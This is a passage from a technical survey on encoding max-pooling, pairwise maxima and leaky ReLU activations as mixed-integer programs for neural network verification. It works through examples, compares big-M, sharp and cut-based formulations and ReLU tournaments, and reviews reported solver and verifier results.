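The gain can be larger when the pieces depend on the same inputs, as neighbouring convolution outputs do. Let $f_1 = 2s$ and $f_2 = s + 1$, with $s$ between 0 and 4. Their ranges are $[0, 8]$ and $[1, 5]$, so the standard constants are 5 and 7. These constants assume that one piece can be at its highest while the other is at its lowest. But both pieces rise with $s$, so $f_2$ exceeds $f_1$ by at most 1, and $f_1$ exceeds $f_2$ by at most 3. At $s = 1$, where both pieces equal 2, the linear relaxation of the standard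 encoding allows $y$ up to 4.92. The tightened relaxation allows $y$ up to 2.75, which matches the convex hull.

Anderson and colleagues compare their constants with those of Tjeng and colleagues and find the older ones looser because they bound the two pieces separately and don't account for which piece attains the maximum. For domains other than boxes, the best constants come from solving one linear program for each ordered pair of pieces, which means 12 programs for a 2×2 window and 72 for a 3×3 one. Restricting each program to the region where the piece assumed to attain the maximum actually does so can make the constants smaller still.

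### The rest of the family

The other inequalities mix weights from different pieces. With $d$ pieces and $n$ inputs, there are $d^n$ ways to choose a piece for each input's weight. The inequalities for all these choices, together with the lower bounds, give the full sharp formulation.

For a plain pooling window the family is much smaller than this count suggests. Input $i$ has weight 1 in its own piece and 0 in all the others, so there are only two different choices per input, and the whole family amounts to

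$$y \le \sum_i \min\big\{\, u_i a_i,\ \ x_i - l_i(1 - a_i) \,\big\}.$$

Choosing one of the two terms for each $i$ gives $2^k$ linear inequalities, which is 16 for a 2×2 window and 512 for a 3×3 window. The tightened big-M constraint for input $\ell$ is the inequality that uses the second term for $\ell$ and the first term for every other input.

In the example window, taking the first term throughout gives $y \le 4a_1 + 3a_2 + 5a_4$. The solution with $y = 4.54$ violates it, because the right-hand side is only 4.08 there. Now add two copies of this inequality to the tightened limit from $x_4$:

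$$3y \le x_4 + 10a_1 + 7a_2 + 10a_4 \le x_4 + 10.$$

At $x_4 = 3.5$ this gives $y \le 4.5$, so a single extra inequality tightens the relaxation to the convex hull at this point.

Taking the second term throughout gives a stronger version of the relaxation in Planet, a verifier that Ehlers published in 2017. According to Bunel and colleagues, Planet bounds a pooling unit by $y \le \sum_i (x_i - l_i) + \max_i l_i$. The inequality from this family replaces $\max_i l_i$ with $\sum_i l_i a_i$, which is never larger. Planet's upper bound alone is weak in the middle of the box. At the sample point, it allows $y$ to be as large as 6.5.

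A modeller who would rather not list 512 inequalities can add one continuous variable $t_i$ per input, with

$$t_i \le u_i a_i, \qquad t_i \le x_i - l_i(1 - a_i), \qquad y \le t_1 + \dots + t_k.$$

Some choice of the $t_i$ satisfies these constraints if and only if $y$ satisfies the whole family. A 3×3 window then needs 9 extra variables, compared with 81 in Balas's formulation. This shortcut relies on treating the window's inputs as independent. If the pieces are convolution outputs written in terms of the previous layer, the family is larger but accounts for the inputs they share.

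### Finding the most violated inequality

When there are too many inequalities to list, the solver can start without them and add them as needed. It solves the relaxation, looks for an inequality that the solution violates, adds it and solves again. The added inequalities are called cuts, and finding a violated inequality is called the separation problem.

Separation is easy here because the right-hand side is a sum with one term per input, and the choice for one input doesn't affect the others. For each input, the separation routine picks the piece that makes its term smallest. If $y$ exceeds the resulting total, these choices give the most violated inequality. Otherwise, the solution satisfies the entire family. With $n$ inputs and $d$ pieces, a naive implementation compares $d$ choices per input and sums over $d$ pieces for each choice, which takes time proportional to $nd^2$. Sorting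 each input's weights once in advance lets running totals replace the repeated sums and reduces the time to $nd$.

A ReLU with 30 inputs already has more than a billion inequalities, yet the routine makes only 30 choices between two terms. The ReLU of $x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$ is small enough to follow by hand. Its big-M relaxation allowed an output of 0.25 at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, with the binary variable $\delta$ at one half. The routine compares $x_i$ with $\delta$ for each input and keeps the smaller, which is $\delta$ for the first input and $x_2$ for the second. The cut is

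$$y \le \delta + x_2 - 1.5\,\delta = x_2 - 0.5\,\delta.$$

At $x_2 = 0$ it forces $\delta$ and $y$ to be 0, the correct output.

### Sharpness that survives branching

A sharp formulation guarantees a tight relaxation only before the solver fixes any binary variables. Suppose we take the standard encoding of the example window and add the inequalities in $x$ and $y$ that describe the convex hull. The result is sharp, and at the sample point it allows 4.5. But the added inequalities do not contain $a_4$, so when the solver fixes $a_4 = 0$, the limit falls only to 4.22, the same value as without them.

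Anderson and colleagues define a formulation as hereditarily sharp if it stays sharp when any of the binary variables are fixed. Their formulation has this property because setting $a_j = 0$ gives piece $j$ no weight in the average, which leaves the upper limit for the maximum of the other pieces. In the example window, fixing $a_4 = 0$ in the tightened constraints leaves $y \le 2 + 3a_2$ and $y \le 2 + 3a_1$, which together give $y \le 3.5$. Since $y \ge x_4 = 3.5$, the relaxation now allows only the correct output. For any larger $x_4$ the branch would be infeasible immediately, whereas the standard encoding had to branch a second time.

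### Two pieces and three

With two pieces, the sharp formulation is ideal. To see why, take the average that gives the upper limit on $y$, with points $p_1$ and $p_2$ and positive weights $a_1$ and $a_2$. That upper limit must be at least $f_2(x)$, or no $y$ would be feasible, so

$$a_1 f_1(p_1) + a_2 f_2(p_2) \ \ge\ f_2(x) = a_1 f_2(p_1) + a_2 f_2(p_2).$$

The terms in $p_2$ cancel, leaving $f_1(p_1) \ge f_2(p_1)$, so $p_1$ lies where piece 1 attains the maximum. Swapping the roles shows that $p_2$ lies where piece 2 does. The relaxed upper limit therefore equals the true one, and a separate argument establishes the same for the lower limit. This result covers every ReLU, and the same paper's result for leaky ReLU is another instance of it.

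With three pieces the cancellation leaves two terms on each side, and one piece can compensate for another. Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with

$$y = \max\{1 - x,\ 0,\ x - 2\}.$$

The captions give the domain as 0 to 2, but the plotted curves need 0 to 3. The three pieces attain the maximum on $[0,1]$, $[1,2]$ and $[2,3]$, respectively. Take $x = 1.75$ with $a_2 = a_3 = \tfrac12$. An ideal formulation can average only a point from $[1,2]$ and a point from $[2,3]$. The pair with the largest $y$ is 1 and 2.5, which gives $y = 0.25$. The relaxed version can also average 0.5 and 3, which gives $y = 0.5$, because it allows the constant piece to be used at 0.5, where that piece is not the maximum.

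Because there is only one input, the tightened big-M constraints are the whole family:

$$y \le 1 - x + 2a_2 + 3a_3, \qquad y \le a_1 + a_3, \qquad y \le x - 2 + 3a_1 + 2a_2.$$

One vertex of this relaxation is $x = 0.75$, $y = 0.25$, with $a_1 = 0$, $a_2 = 0.75$ and $a_3 = 0.25$. The output is correct, but it comes from the first piece, whose weight $a_1$ is zero. A solver that reaches this vertex has to branch even though $x$ and $y$ are already correct.

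The example also shows a limit of hereditary sharpness. If the solver fixes $a_3 = 0$, only inputs up to 2 should remain, since the third piece is largest beyond that. But $x = 2.25$, $y = 0.25$, $a_1 = 0.25$, $a_2 = 0.75$ satisfies every constraint. The upper bound on $y$ is as tight as possible for the maximum of the first two pieces, but the constraints still allow some inputs on which the third piece is largest.

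### Numbering the alternatives in binary

All these formulations use one binary variable per alternative. Since $r$ bits have $2^r$ settings, about $\log_2 k$ bits are enough to number $k$ alternatives. A 2×2 window therefore needs two bits instead of four, and a 3×3 window needs four instead of nine.

Vielma shows that the hull construction works with any distinct labels made of zeros and ones, and that the result is always ideal. How the labels are assigned to the alternatives does not matter if they are unit vectors, but with short binary codes it can change the number of inequalities considerably. Finding the inequalities for such codes may also require a demanding convex hull computation.

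Writing the constraints by hand is easy but gives a weak relaxation. Give the three remaining inputs of the example window the codes 00, 01 and 10, with bits $p$ and $q$, exclude 11 by $p + q \le 1$, and relax each upper limit by its standard constant times the number of wrong bits:

$$y \le x_1 + 5(p + q), \quad y \le x_2 + 4(1 + p - q), \quad y \le x_4 + 2(1 - p + q).$$

At the sample point this allows $y = 5.67$, which is more than the window's largest possible output. When both bits are near one half, each bit differs from its value in every code by about one half, so all the limits are loose at once.

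A safer method keeps the $a_i$ as continuous variables and requires only the bits to be whole numbers. For a window of four inputs with codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, the links are

$$p = a_3 + a_4, \qquad q = a_2 + a_4.$$

Since $a_i \ge 0$ and $a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4 = 1$, each setting of the bits forces one $a_i$ to 1 and the rest to 0. The relaxation is as tight as before, because $p$ and $q$ are just sums of existing variables. This formulation has fewer binary variables but two more variables in total.

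The two encodings branch differently. Fixing a bit always eliminates half of the candidates, whereas fixing $a_4 = 0$ eliminates only one. But fixing $a_4 = 1$ determines the choice for the window in one step, which takes two steps with bits. Vielma and Nemhauser describe a worse case in *Modeling Disjunctive Constraints with a Logarithmic Number of Binary Variables and Constraints*, where fixing one bit of an encoding has little effect until the others are fixed too.

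The evidence for binary numbering comes from a different problem, modelling piecewise-linear functions of one or two variables. Vielma and Nemhauser found that their logarithmic formulations of these functions could run significantly faster than the usual ones. Their proof of tightness relies on each alternative being a face of a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle), which the alternatives of a pooling window generally are not. *A geometric way to build strong mixed-integer programming formulations* (2018) extends ideal formulations of logarithmic size to discontinuous piecewise-linear functions and to structures from robotics and power systems. It is an open question whether such formulations would help with a maximum over many inputs.

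### What the cuts achieved

Anderson and colleagues tested their cuts on two small MNIST classifiers with the same architecture. Each has a convolutional layer with 676 ReLUs, a second convolutional layer without ReLUs, a dense layer of 16 ReLUs and ten outputs. One was trained normally and the other with L1 regularization, which penalizes the size of the weights and pushes many of them towards zero. For each network, they drew 100 test images, chose a random wrong class for each, and used Gurobi to search for the largest lead that class could gain when every pixel changed by at most 0.1. Each run used a single thread and had a 30-minute limit.

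| Method | Mean time, ordinary training | Mean time, L1 regularization |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M with the new cuts | 174 s | 9 s |
| Big-M with Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| Big-M without cuts | 1,800 s | 1,646 s |
| Extended formulation | 890 s | 1,120 s |

The times in the table are shifted geometric means, which give a few very long runs less influence than an ordinary average. Unfinished runs count as 1,800 seconds, so the table probably understates how much longer the slower methods take. On the first network, big-M with Gurobi's own cuts failed to finish 79 of the 100 problems, and the extended formulation failed to finish 19. On the second, the new cuts solved every problem in under two minutes and faster than any other method.

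The extended formulation is as tight for a single ReLU as all the cuts together, but it took about five times as long on the first network. On the second network, it was slower than even plain big-M. In that network, 73% of the ReLUs were stable, compared with 28% in the first, and the big-M methods benefited much more from this than the extended formulation did. In the conference version of the work, Anderson and colleagues also tried harder problems, on which a few rounds of cuts nearly matched the bounds of a leading solver in a tiny fraction of its time.

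All of these tests used ReLU networks, and the paper reports no running times for max-pooling or for maxout units, which output the largest of several learned affine functions. Later work has also tended to use ReLUs. In *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) compare training methods, bound tightening and a new way of scaling the weights on three benchmark problems. They point out that big-M constants grow exponentially with the number of layers, which is another reason to choose them carefully.

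Cuts would probably help less for a plain pooling window than they did for ReLUs. A ReLU's big-M error grows with the number of inputs in its weighted sum, and a pooling window has only a few inputs and no sum. In the example, the tightened constants removed most of the error before any cut was added. Tightening the constants adds no variables or constraints, so there is little reason not to do it. Cuts seem more promising when pooling is merged with the convolution before it, since each piece is then a weighted sum of many shared inputs, but this has not been measured.

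## Writing a maximum with ReLUs

The encodings so far use constraints specific to the maximum. Some verifiers accept only linear layers and ReLUs, but they can still handle max-pooling because a few ReLUs can compute a maximum exactly.

### The tournament

For any two numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$\max(a, b) = b + \max(a-b, 0) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b).$$

If $a$ is larger, the ReLU adds its lead over $b$, and the sum is $a$. Otherwise the ReLU outputs 0 and $b$ remains.

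For more than two inputs, we can take the maximum of each pair, then pair the results and repeat until one value remains. Each pairwise maximum uses one ReLU and reduces the number of values by one, so $k$ inputs need $k-1$ ReLUs, however we arrange the pairs. If we pair as many values as possible in each round, this takes $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ rounds. A 2×2 window therefore needs three ReLUs in two rounds, and a 3×3 window needs eight ReLUs in four rounds.

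### Using only standard layers

The formula adds $b$ to the output of a ReLU, so $b$ itself has to bypass that ReLU. A plain feed-forward network has no such bypass. Each layer receives only the outputs of the ReLUs before it, and a ReLU would turn a negative $b$ into 0. Bunel and colleagues get around this by shifting $b$ by a proven lower bound $l_b$:

$$\max(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-l_b) + l_b.$$

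Since $b - l_b$ is never negative, the second ReLU leaves it unchanged, and adding $l_b$ restores $b$. The bound has to be correct. If $a=-3$, $b=-1$ and $l_b$ is wrongly set to 0, the formula gives 0 instead of $-1$.

The second ReLU is stable, so each match still needs only one binary variable. The more common construction needs no bounds and replaces $b$ with $\mathrm{ReLU}(b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-b)$. It takes $3(k-1)$ ReLUs in all (Šíma and Cabessa, 2025, *The Power of Max Pooling Layer*). It is worse for a MILP because both extra ReLUs are unstable whenever $b$ can change sign. If the pooling layer follows a ReLU layer, its inputs are never negative, so $l_b = 0$ is always a correct bound.

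Bunel and colleagues needed the conversion to compare verifiers. One of these, Reluplex (Katz and colleagues, 2017), extends the simplex method with rules for ReLUs, but its first version had no rule for a maximum. One of the benchmarks, Collision Detection, has a max-pooling layer, and Bunel and colleagues also express compound properties as extra pooling layers. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer's *DNNV*, which presents a tool for translating problems between verifiers, describes Collision Detection as 500 robustness properties of an 80-neuron network that predicts whether two simulated vehicles will collide. Converting the pooling to fully connected ReLU layers let both a generalized version of Reluplex and its successor, Marabou, run the benchmark.

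### Comparison with the direct encoding

The table compares the tournament with the direct encoding, which has one binary variable per input. The counts are for the case where nothing is stable. The output of each ReLU in the tournament counts as a variable, and the winners of the matches are expressions in these variables.

| | Direct, 2×2 | Tournament, 2×2 | Direct, 3×3 | Tournament, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
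| Binary variables | 4 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Settings of the binary variables | 4 | 8 | 9 | 256 |
| Continuous variables | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Inequalities | 8 | 12 | 18 | 32 |
| Equations | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The tournament uses one fewer binary variable per window but has many more settings, and most of the extra ones are redundant. If the solver has fixed the final of a 2×2 window so that the first pair wins, the match within the second pair no longer affects the output, but its binary variable is still in the program and the solver may branch on it unnecessarily. However, either branch on the final eliminates half of the candidates, as fixing a bit does when the inputs are numbered in binary.

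With two inputs, the two encodings have equally tight relaxations if they use the same bounds on the difference $a - b$. For the earlier pieces $2s$ and $s+1$, the tournament's relaxation can reach 4.92 at $s = 1$ when the bounds on the difference are computed from the pieces' separate ranges. Exact bounds on the difference lower this to 2.75, as they did for the direct encoding.

### The example window in two rounds

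In the example window, $x_3$ has already dropped out, and the remaining bounds are $[0,4]$ for $x_1$, $[1,3]$ for $x_2$ and $[2,5]$ for $x_4$. Let $x_1$ play $x_2$ first, with the winner $m$ going on to meet $x_4$:

$$m = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = x_4 + \mathrm{ReLU}(m - x_4).$$

The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between $-3$ and 3. At the sample point, $x_1 = x_2 = 2$, so the difference is 0. Under the triangle relaxation, the first ReLU's output can then be as large as $\tfrac{3}{6}(0+3) = 1.5$, so $m$ can be as large as 3.5.

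The second match needs bounds on $m - x_4$, which depend on how we bound $m$. A maximum never exceeds the largest upper bound among its inputs, so $m \le 4$. Interval arithmetic on the formula gives only $m \le 6$, because it adds the largest $x_2$, which is 3, to the largest output of the ReLU, also 3. These values can't occur together, since the ReLU outputs 3 only when $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 1$. Both methods give a lower bound of 1.

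| Upper bound on $m$ | Range of $m - x_4$ | Largest relaxed ReLU at $m = x_4 = 3.5$ | Largest $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $[-4, 2]$ | $\tfrac{2}{6}\cdot 4 \approx 1.33$ | 4.83 |
| 6 | $[-4, 4]$ | $\tfrac{4}{8}\cdot 4 = 2$ | 5.5 |

With the better bound, the tournament is slightly tighter at this point than the standard direct encoding, which allowed 4.89. The relaxation allows an output the window can never produce if the worse bound is used. The order of the comparisons matters much less. The limit is 4.80 if $x_1$ is compared with $x_4$ first, and 4.86 if $x_2$ is compared with $x_4$ first.

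So the quality of a tournament depends on the bounds on the differences that enter its ReLUs. A program that converts pooling to ReLUs and treats the result as an ordinary network can easily get the worse bounds, because nothing in the converted network marks $m$ as a maximum. On ACAS, a set of ReLU networks for aircraft collision avoidance, Bunel and colleagues found that their MILP was much slower with bounds from interval arithmetic than from linear programs.

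One more inequality closes the remaining gap at the sample point. Let $\delta$ be the binary variable of the second ReLU, with $\delta = 1$ when $m$ wins. The output is then at most 4 if $m$ wins and at most 5 if $x_4$ wins, so

$$y \le 4\delta + 5(1-\delta) = 5 - \delta.$$

The big-M constraint for the same ReLU gives $y \le x_4 + 2\delta$. Adding twice the extra inequality to this constraint cancels $\delta$ and leaves $3y \le x_4 + 10$, or $y \le 4.5$ at $x_4 = 3.5$. If the upper bound on $m$ is 6, the extra inequality becomes $y \le 5 + \delta$. The relaxation then still allows $y = 5.5$ at $\delta = \tfrac12$, so the extra inequality doesn't compensate for the loose bound.

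### How many layers a maximum needs

The tournament's depth grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, and for years it was unknown whether a shallower network could compute the same function. One hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers. Šíma and Cabessa prove that this remains true when the inputs are never negative, as after a ReLU layer. Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that the maximum of $n$ numbers always needs $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ hidden layers, as many as the tournament uses.

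Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved the conjecture for networks with integer weights. The tournament uses only weights of 1 and $-1$, so it has the smallest possible depth among these networks. *Depth-Bounds for Neural Networks via the Braid Arrangement* (Grillo, Hertrich and Loho, 2025) proves that the depth must grow at least like $\log \log n$ for networks in which each unit stays linear as long as the order of the inputs stays the same.

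Without such restrictions the conjecture is false. *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, by Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), computes the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers instead of three, and the maximum of $n$ numbers with $\lceil \log_3(n-2) \rceil + 1$ hidden layers. In 2026, computer searches extended the two-layer result to eight numbers in Wang and Basu's *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, and to twelve in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, by Rueß and colleagues. In October 2026, *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, by Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, proved that two hidden layers suffice for any number of inputs. Two hidden layers can therefore represent every function that a ReLU network of any depth computes. The paper gives two proofs, one of which the proof checker Lean has verified. Zimmermann's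 *Two hidden layer suffice* (2026) proves the same theorem independently, as do Tallavarjula and Rastegar.

The saving in depth requires more width. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) gives an explicit network for six numbers with 17 ReLUs in the first hidden layer and 41 in the second, although these widths may not be the smallest. A tournament without bypasses needs three layers but only 15 ReLUs. In the general construction of Brunck and colleagues, one formula sums $n! \cdot 2^{n-2}$ terms, which is more than 46 million for a 3×3 window. *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (Safran, 2026) shows that the width of a shallow network must grow faster than the number of inputs.

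These theorems are about which functions a network of a given depth can represent. They do not show how long a solver will take, which depends more on the number of unstable ReLUs and the tightness of the relaxation. Replacing a three-layer tournament of 15 ReLUs with a two-layer network of 58 would probably slow a verifier down.

Šíma and Cabessa give another constant-depth construction, for inputs of limited precision. They developed it for AppMax, which uses linear programming to estimate the error of networks with reduced precision. For each input, the construction computes a penalty large enough to push the input to 0 unless it is the maximum. For 16-bit whole numbers, a four-layer version uses $n^2 + n + 1$ ReLUs and weights of up to 256. In a big-M encoding, weights this large would widen the bounds and loosen the relaxation.

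### Linear bounds for pooling

Many fast verifiers do not use binary variables. They bound each unit between two linear functions of its inputs, then substitute these functions backwards through the layers to get linear bounds on the outputs in terms of the network's input. This takes far less time than solving a MILP, but it is incomplete, meaning that a property may be true even if the bounds fail to prove it.

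For a ReLU, the upper function is the top edge of the triangle. A pooling unit has several inputs, and there are many ways to choose a plane above its graph. MaxLin, the method of Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, needs only the two highest upper bounds in the window. Let $x_i$ be the input with the highest upper bound and $u_j$ the second-highest upper bound. If $l_i \ge u_j$, input $i$ always wins and $y = x_i$. Otherwise the upper bound is

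$$y \le u_j + \frac{u_i - u_j}{u_i - l_i}\,(x_i - l_i).$$

The right-hand side rises from $u_j$ at $x_i = l_i$ to $u_i$ at $x_i = u_i$. It never falls below $u_j$, so it is at least as large as every other input. It is also at least $x_i$, because this is true at both ends of the range and both sides are linear in $x_i$. MaxLin uses $y \ge x_k$ as the lower bound, where $x_k$ is the input whose range has the highest midpoint.

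In the example window, $x_4$ has the highest upper bound, 5, and the second-highest is 4. The upper bound is therefore

$$y \le 4 + \tfrac13 (x_4 - 2),$$

which is 4.5 at the sample point, the same as the convex hull. Multiplied by 3, it is the inequality $3y \le x_4 + 10$ again. The lower bound is $y \ge x_4$, so at this point MaxLin places the output between 3.5 and 4.5.

The sample point makes MaxLin's upper bound look tighter than it generally is, because it is the centre of the box. At the lowest corner, where $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_4 = 2$, the maximum is 2, but MaxLin's upper bound is 4. Planet's upper bound is exact at this corner but 6.5 at the centre.

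Xiao and colleagues try to minimise the volume between the upper and lower bounds. A linear function's average over a box is its value at the centre, so the upper bound with the lowest value there leaves the least volume. MaxLin's upper bound equals $(u_i + u_j)/2$ at the centre, and no linear upper bound can be lower there, because the centre lies halfway between a point where $x_i = u_i$ and one where $x_j = u_j$.

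They also claim that the upper bound is "block-wise tightest", meaning it leaves the least volume for a ReLU layer and the pooling after it combined. Their proof drops the constant term of the bound, but the claim still holds when all the ReLUs are unstable. A ReLU's upper line maps the midpoint of its input range to $u/2$, the midpoint of its output range, so the argument about the centre applies again. But other planes can tie with MaxLin's. In the example, $y \le \tfrac14 x_1 + \tfrac23 x_4 + \tfrac53$ is valid and also gives 4.5 at the centre, but it gives 3 instead of 4 at the lowest corner and 6 instead of 5 at the highest. Least volume therefore doesn't determine which plane will work best in a particular network.

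### How MaxLin performed

Xiao and colleagues put MaxLin's pooling bounds into two existing verifiers and changed nothing else, so that they could isolate the bounds' effect. For each method, they used a 15-step binary search to find the largest perturbation for which it could certify an image, and averaged the results over ten images for most networks. The networks classified images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and Tiny ImageNet (larger ones in 200 classes).

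MaxLin's biggest gain was on a five-layer MNIST network with 52,872 nodes. When every pixel could change, the certified perturbation was 0.0129 with CNN-Cert's bounds, 0.0182 with those of an earlier method, Ti-Lin, and 0.0271 with MaxLin's. On a Tiny ImageNet network with 703,512 nodes, MaxLin's certified perturbation was only 4% larger than Ti-Lin's, and each image took about three hours.

Xiao and colleagues report results for MaxLin against 3DCertify, which searches for a good upper plane, on eleven networks. MaxLin improved on 3DCertify by 39.94% on one network and by between 1% and 6.2% on nine others, but did 1.43% worse on the last, which uses sigmoid units. Its speed advantage was more consistent, as it ran between 1.2 and 5.1 times as fast.

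They also compared MaxLin with verifiers that use branch and bound, on 100 images and one CIFAR-10 network. MaxLin certified up to 9.1% more than α,β-CROWN, a winner of the field's annual competition, and was up to 96.5 times faster. Branching can in principle settle cases that a single pass of linear bounds cannot, so this result suggests that the other tools' treatment of pooling limited their performance, though one network is too few to show how general the problem is.

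### Rewriting, bounding or branching

Verifiers use all three approaches. The original Reluplex depended on rewriting, but Marabou now accepts max-pooling layers directly. *CAPM* (2024), a verifier for networks with pooling, also rewrites each pooling unit as several ReLUs. It bounds each intermediate maximum by the largest upper bound among the inputs so far. This avoids the loose upper bound in the example, giving 4 instead of 6 for $m$.

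CNN-Cert, DeepPoly and 3DCertify bound the pooling unit with linear functions, as MaxLin does. Planet combines linear constraints with branching on the pooling unit itself, using one case for each input that could be the largest.

A complete verifier needs more than linear bounds and ReLU branching to handle max-pooling. Even after it has fixed every ReLU, the pooling unit still has several linear pieces, and there is a gap between its upper and lower bounds. To close that gap, the verifier must rewrite the pooling as ReLUs, branch on which input is largest, or split the input region into smaller parts.

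## Leaky ReLU and other activations with few linear pieces

Besides pairwise maxima, a single ReLU can express several other activation functions. The most common is leaky ReLU, which computes

$$y = \max(\alpha v, v), \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1,$$

where $v$ is the unit's weighted sum and $\alpha$ is a small slope, such as 0.1. Positive inputs pass through unchanged, and negative ones shrink by the factor $\alpha$ instead of becoming zero. A ReLU whose input is always negative has a constant output, so training can no longer adjust its weights. The small slope avoids this.

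Leaky ReLU can also replace curved activations that a MILP can't encode exactly. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) substitutes it for GELU, the activation used in the language model GPT-2, and reports essentially no loss in performance on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The paper ran a solver on a far smaller model, with about 8,000 parameters.

### One binary variable

Suppose we have bounds $l \le v \le u$ with $l < 0 < u$. Anderson and colleagues encode leaky ReLU with four inequalities and one binary variable $\delta$:

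$$y \ge v, \qquad y \ge \alpha v,$$

$$y \le v - (1-\alpha)\,l\,(1-\delta), \qquad y \le \alpha v + (1-\alpha)\,u\,\delta.$$

When $\delta = 1$, the third inequality becomes $y \le v$, so $y = v$. The second then requires $v \ge \alpha v$, which holds only if $v \ge 0$, and the fourth reduces to $v \le u$. When $\delta = 0$, the fourth becomes $y \le \alpha v$, so $y = \alpha v$. The first then requires $v \le 0$, and the third reduces to $v \ge l$. Each value of $\delta$ therefore gives one piece of the function without excluding any of that piece's inputs.

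With $l = -2$, $u = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the upper limits are $y \le v + 1.8(1-\delta)$ and $y \le 0.1v + 2.7\delta$. At $v = -1$, setting $\delta = 0$ gives $y = -0.1$. Setting $\delta = 1$ is impossible because $y$ would have to be at most $-1$ and at least $-0.1$.

### The gap in the relaxation

We can also derive the encoding from that of the ReLU, because

$$\max(\alpha v, v) = \alpha v + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v).$$

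The right-hand side equals $\alpha v + (1-\alpha)v = v$ for positive $v$ and $\alpha v$ for negative $v$. Multiplying the four ReLU inequalities by $1-\alpha$ and adding $\alpha v$ to both sides gives the four inequalities above. This change of variables maps corners of one relaxation to corners of the other and leaves $\delta$ unchanged, so the encoding, like the ReLU encoding, is ideal for a single input.

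It also scales the error. The relaxation of a ReLU is loosest at $v = 0$, where it allows an output of $-lu/(u-l)$ instead of 0. The term $\alpha v$ is exact, so the largest gap for leaky ReLU is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{-lu}{u-l}.$$

In the example this is $0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023) draw the same triangle in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*. The formula above is the height at which the triangle's upper edge crosses $v = 0$.

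A verifier that accepts only plain ReLU layers cannot directly add $\alpha v$. One could write $\mathrm{ReLU}(v) - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-v)$ instead, but both ReLUs are unstable whenever $v$ can change sign, so this encoding needs two binary variables. Its relaxation is also looser, allowing outputs from $-0.12$ to 1.2 at $v = 0$, compared with 0 to 1.08 for the direct encoding. Shifting $v$ by its lower bound, as for pairwise maxima, avoids the second unstable unit.

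When $v$ is a weighted sum of many inputs from a box, the four inequalities are no longer sharp, for the same reason as with a ReLU. Anderson and colleagues restore an ideal formulation by adding one inequality for each subset of the inputs. There are exponentially many of these inequalities, but finding the most violated one takes time proportional to the number of inputs. Each is a ReLU cut multiplied by $1-\alpha$, plus $\alpha v$, so existing ReLU separation code can be reused with little change.

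Take the earlier sum $v = x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$, with both inputs between 0 and 1. At $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ the correct output is $-0.05$, but the four inequalities allow 0.175. The ReLU cut $y \le x_2 - 0.5\delta$ becomes

$$y \le 0.1(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5) + 0.9(x_2 - 0.5\delta),$$

which at this point is $y \le -0.05 - 0.45\delta$. Since $y$ is at least $-0.05$, this forces $\delta = 0$ and the correct output.

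### Stable units that still pass a signal

Leaky ReLU and ReLU need the same number of binary variables for the same bounds, one per unstable unit. They differ when a unit is stable on the negative side ($u \le 0$). A ReLU then always outputs zero, so we can delete it along with its outgoing weights. A leaky ReLU becomes $y = \alpha v$, which needs no binary variable but still passes a scaled signal to the next layer, so the linear program has to include it.

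The signal also affects the bounds. If $v$ lies between $-5$ and $-1$, a ReLU always outputs 0 and adds no uncertainty to the next layer, whereas a leaky ReLU with $\alpha = 0.1$ can output anything from $-0.5$ to $-0.1$. Unstable units also have slightly wider output ranges, spanning 3.2 instead of 3 in the running example. This offsets some of the gain from the smaller gap and can leave more units unstable in later layers.

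Branching has the same drawback. Fixing $\delta = 0$ removes a ReLU from the subproblem, but a leaky ReLU's output still depends on its inputs. Exact methods that don't use a MILP have a similar drawback. Antal and colleagues propagate sets of possible values through the network and split them at each unstable unit. A ReLU flattens the negative part of the set onto zero, but a leaky ReLU only compresses it.

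If every unit in a layer is stable, the whole layer is linear. Plate and colleagues describe merging such a ReLU layer with the next by multiplying their weight matrices, which also works for leaky ReLU. However, units in a leaky ReLU network cannot be deleted one at a time, as they can in a ReLU network.

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, used the four inequalities to verify robot controllers. They trained three leaky ReLU networks for each robot: one predicts its next state, one controls it, and one computes a Lyapunov function, which is positive everywhere except at the goal and falls at every step. If a MILP finds no state that violates these conditions, the controller brings the modelled robot to its goal from a region around it. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the three networks had 80 hidden units in total, and training with repeated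 MILP checks took three days. Dai and colleagues say the MILPs were the bottleneck. A more accurate model of the quadrotor would have required a network too large for their solver.

### Learned slopes and absolute value

Parametric ReLU learns the slope $\alpha$ during training. After training, $\alpha$ is constant, so the unit is still piecewise linear, but $\alpha$ may be above 1 or below 0 unless the training method restricts it. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) lists parametric ReLU with leaky ReLU among the activations its verifier can handle.

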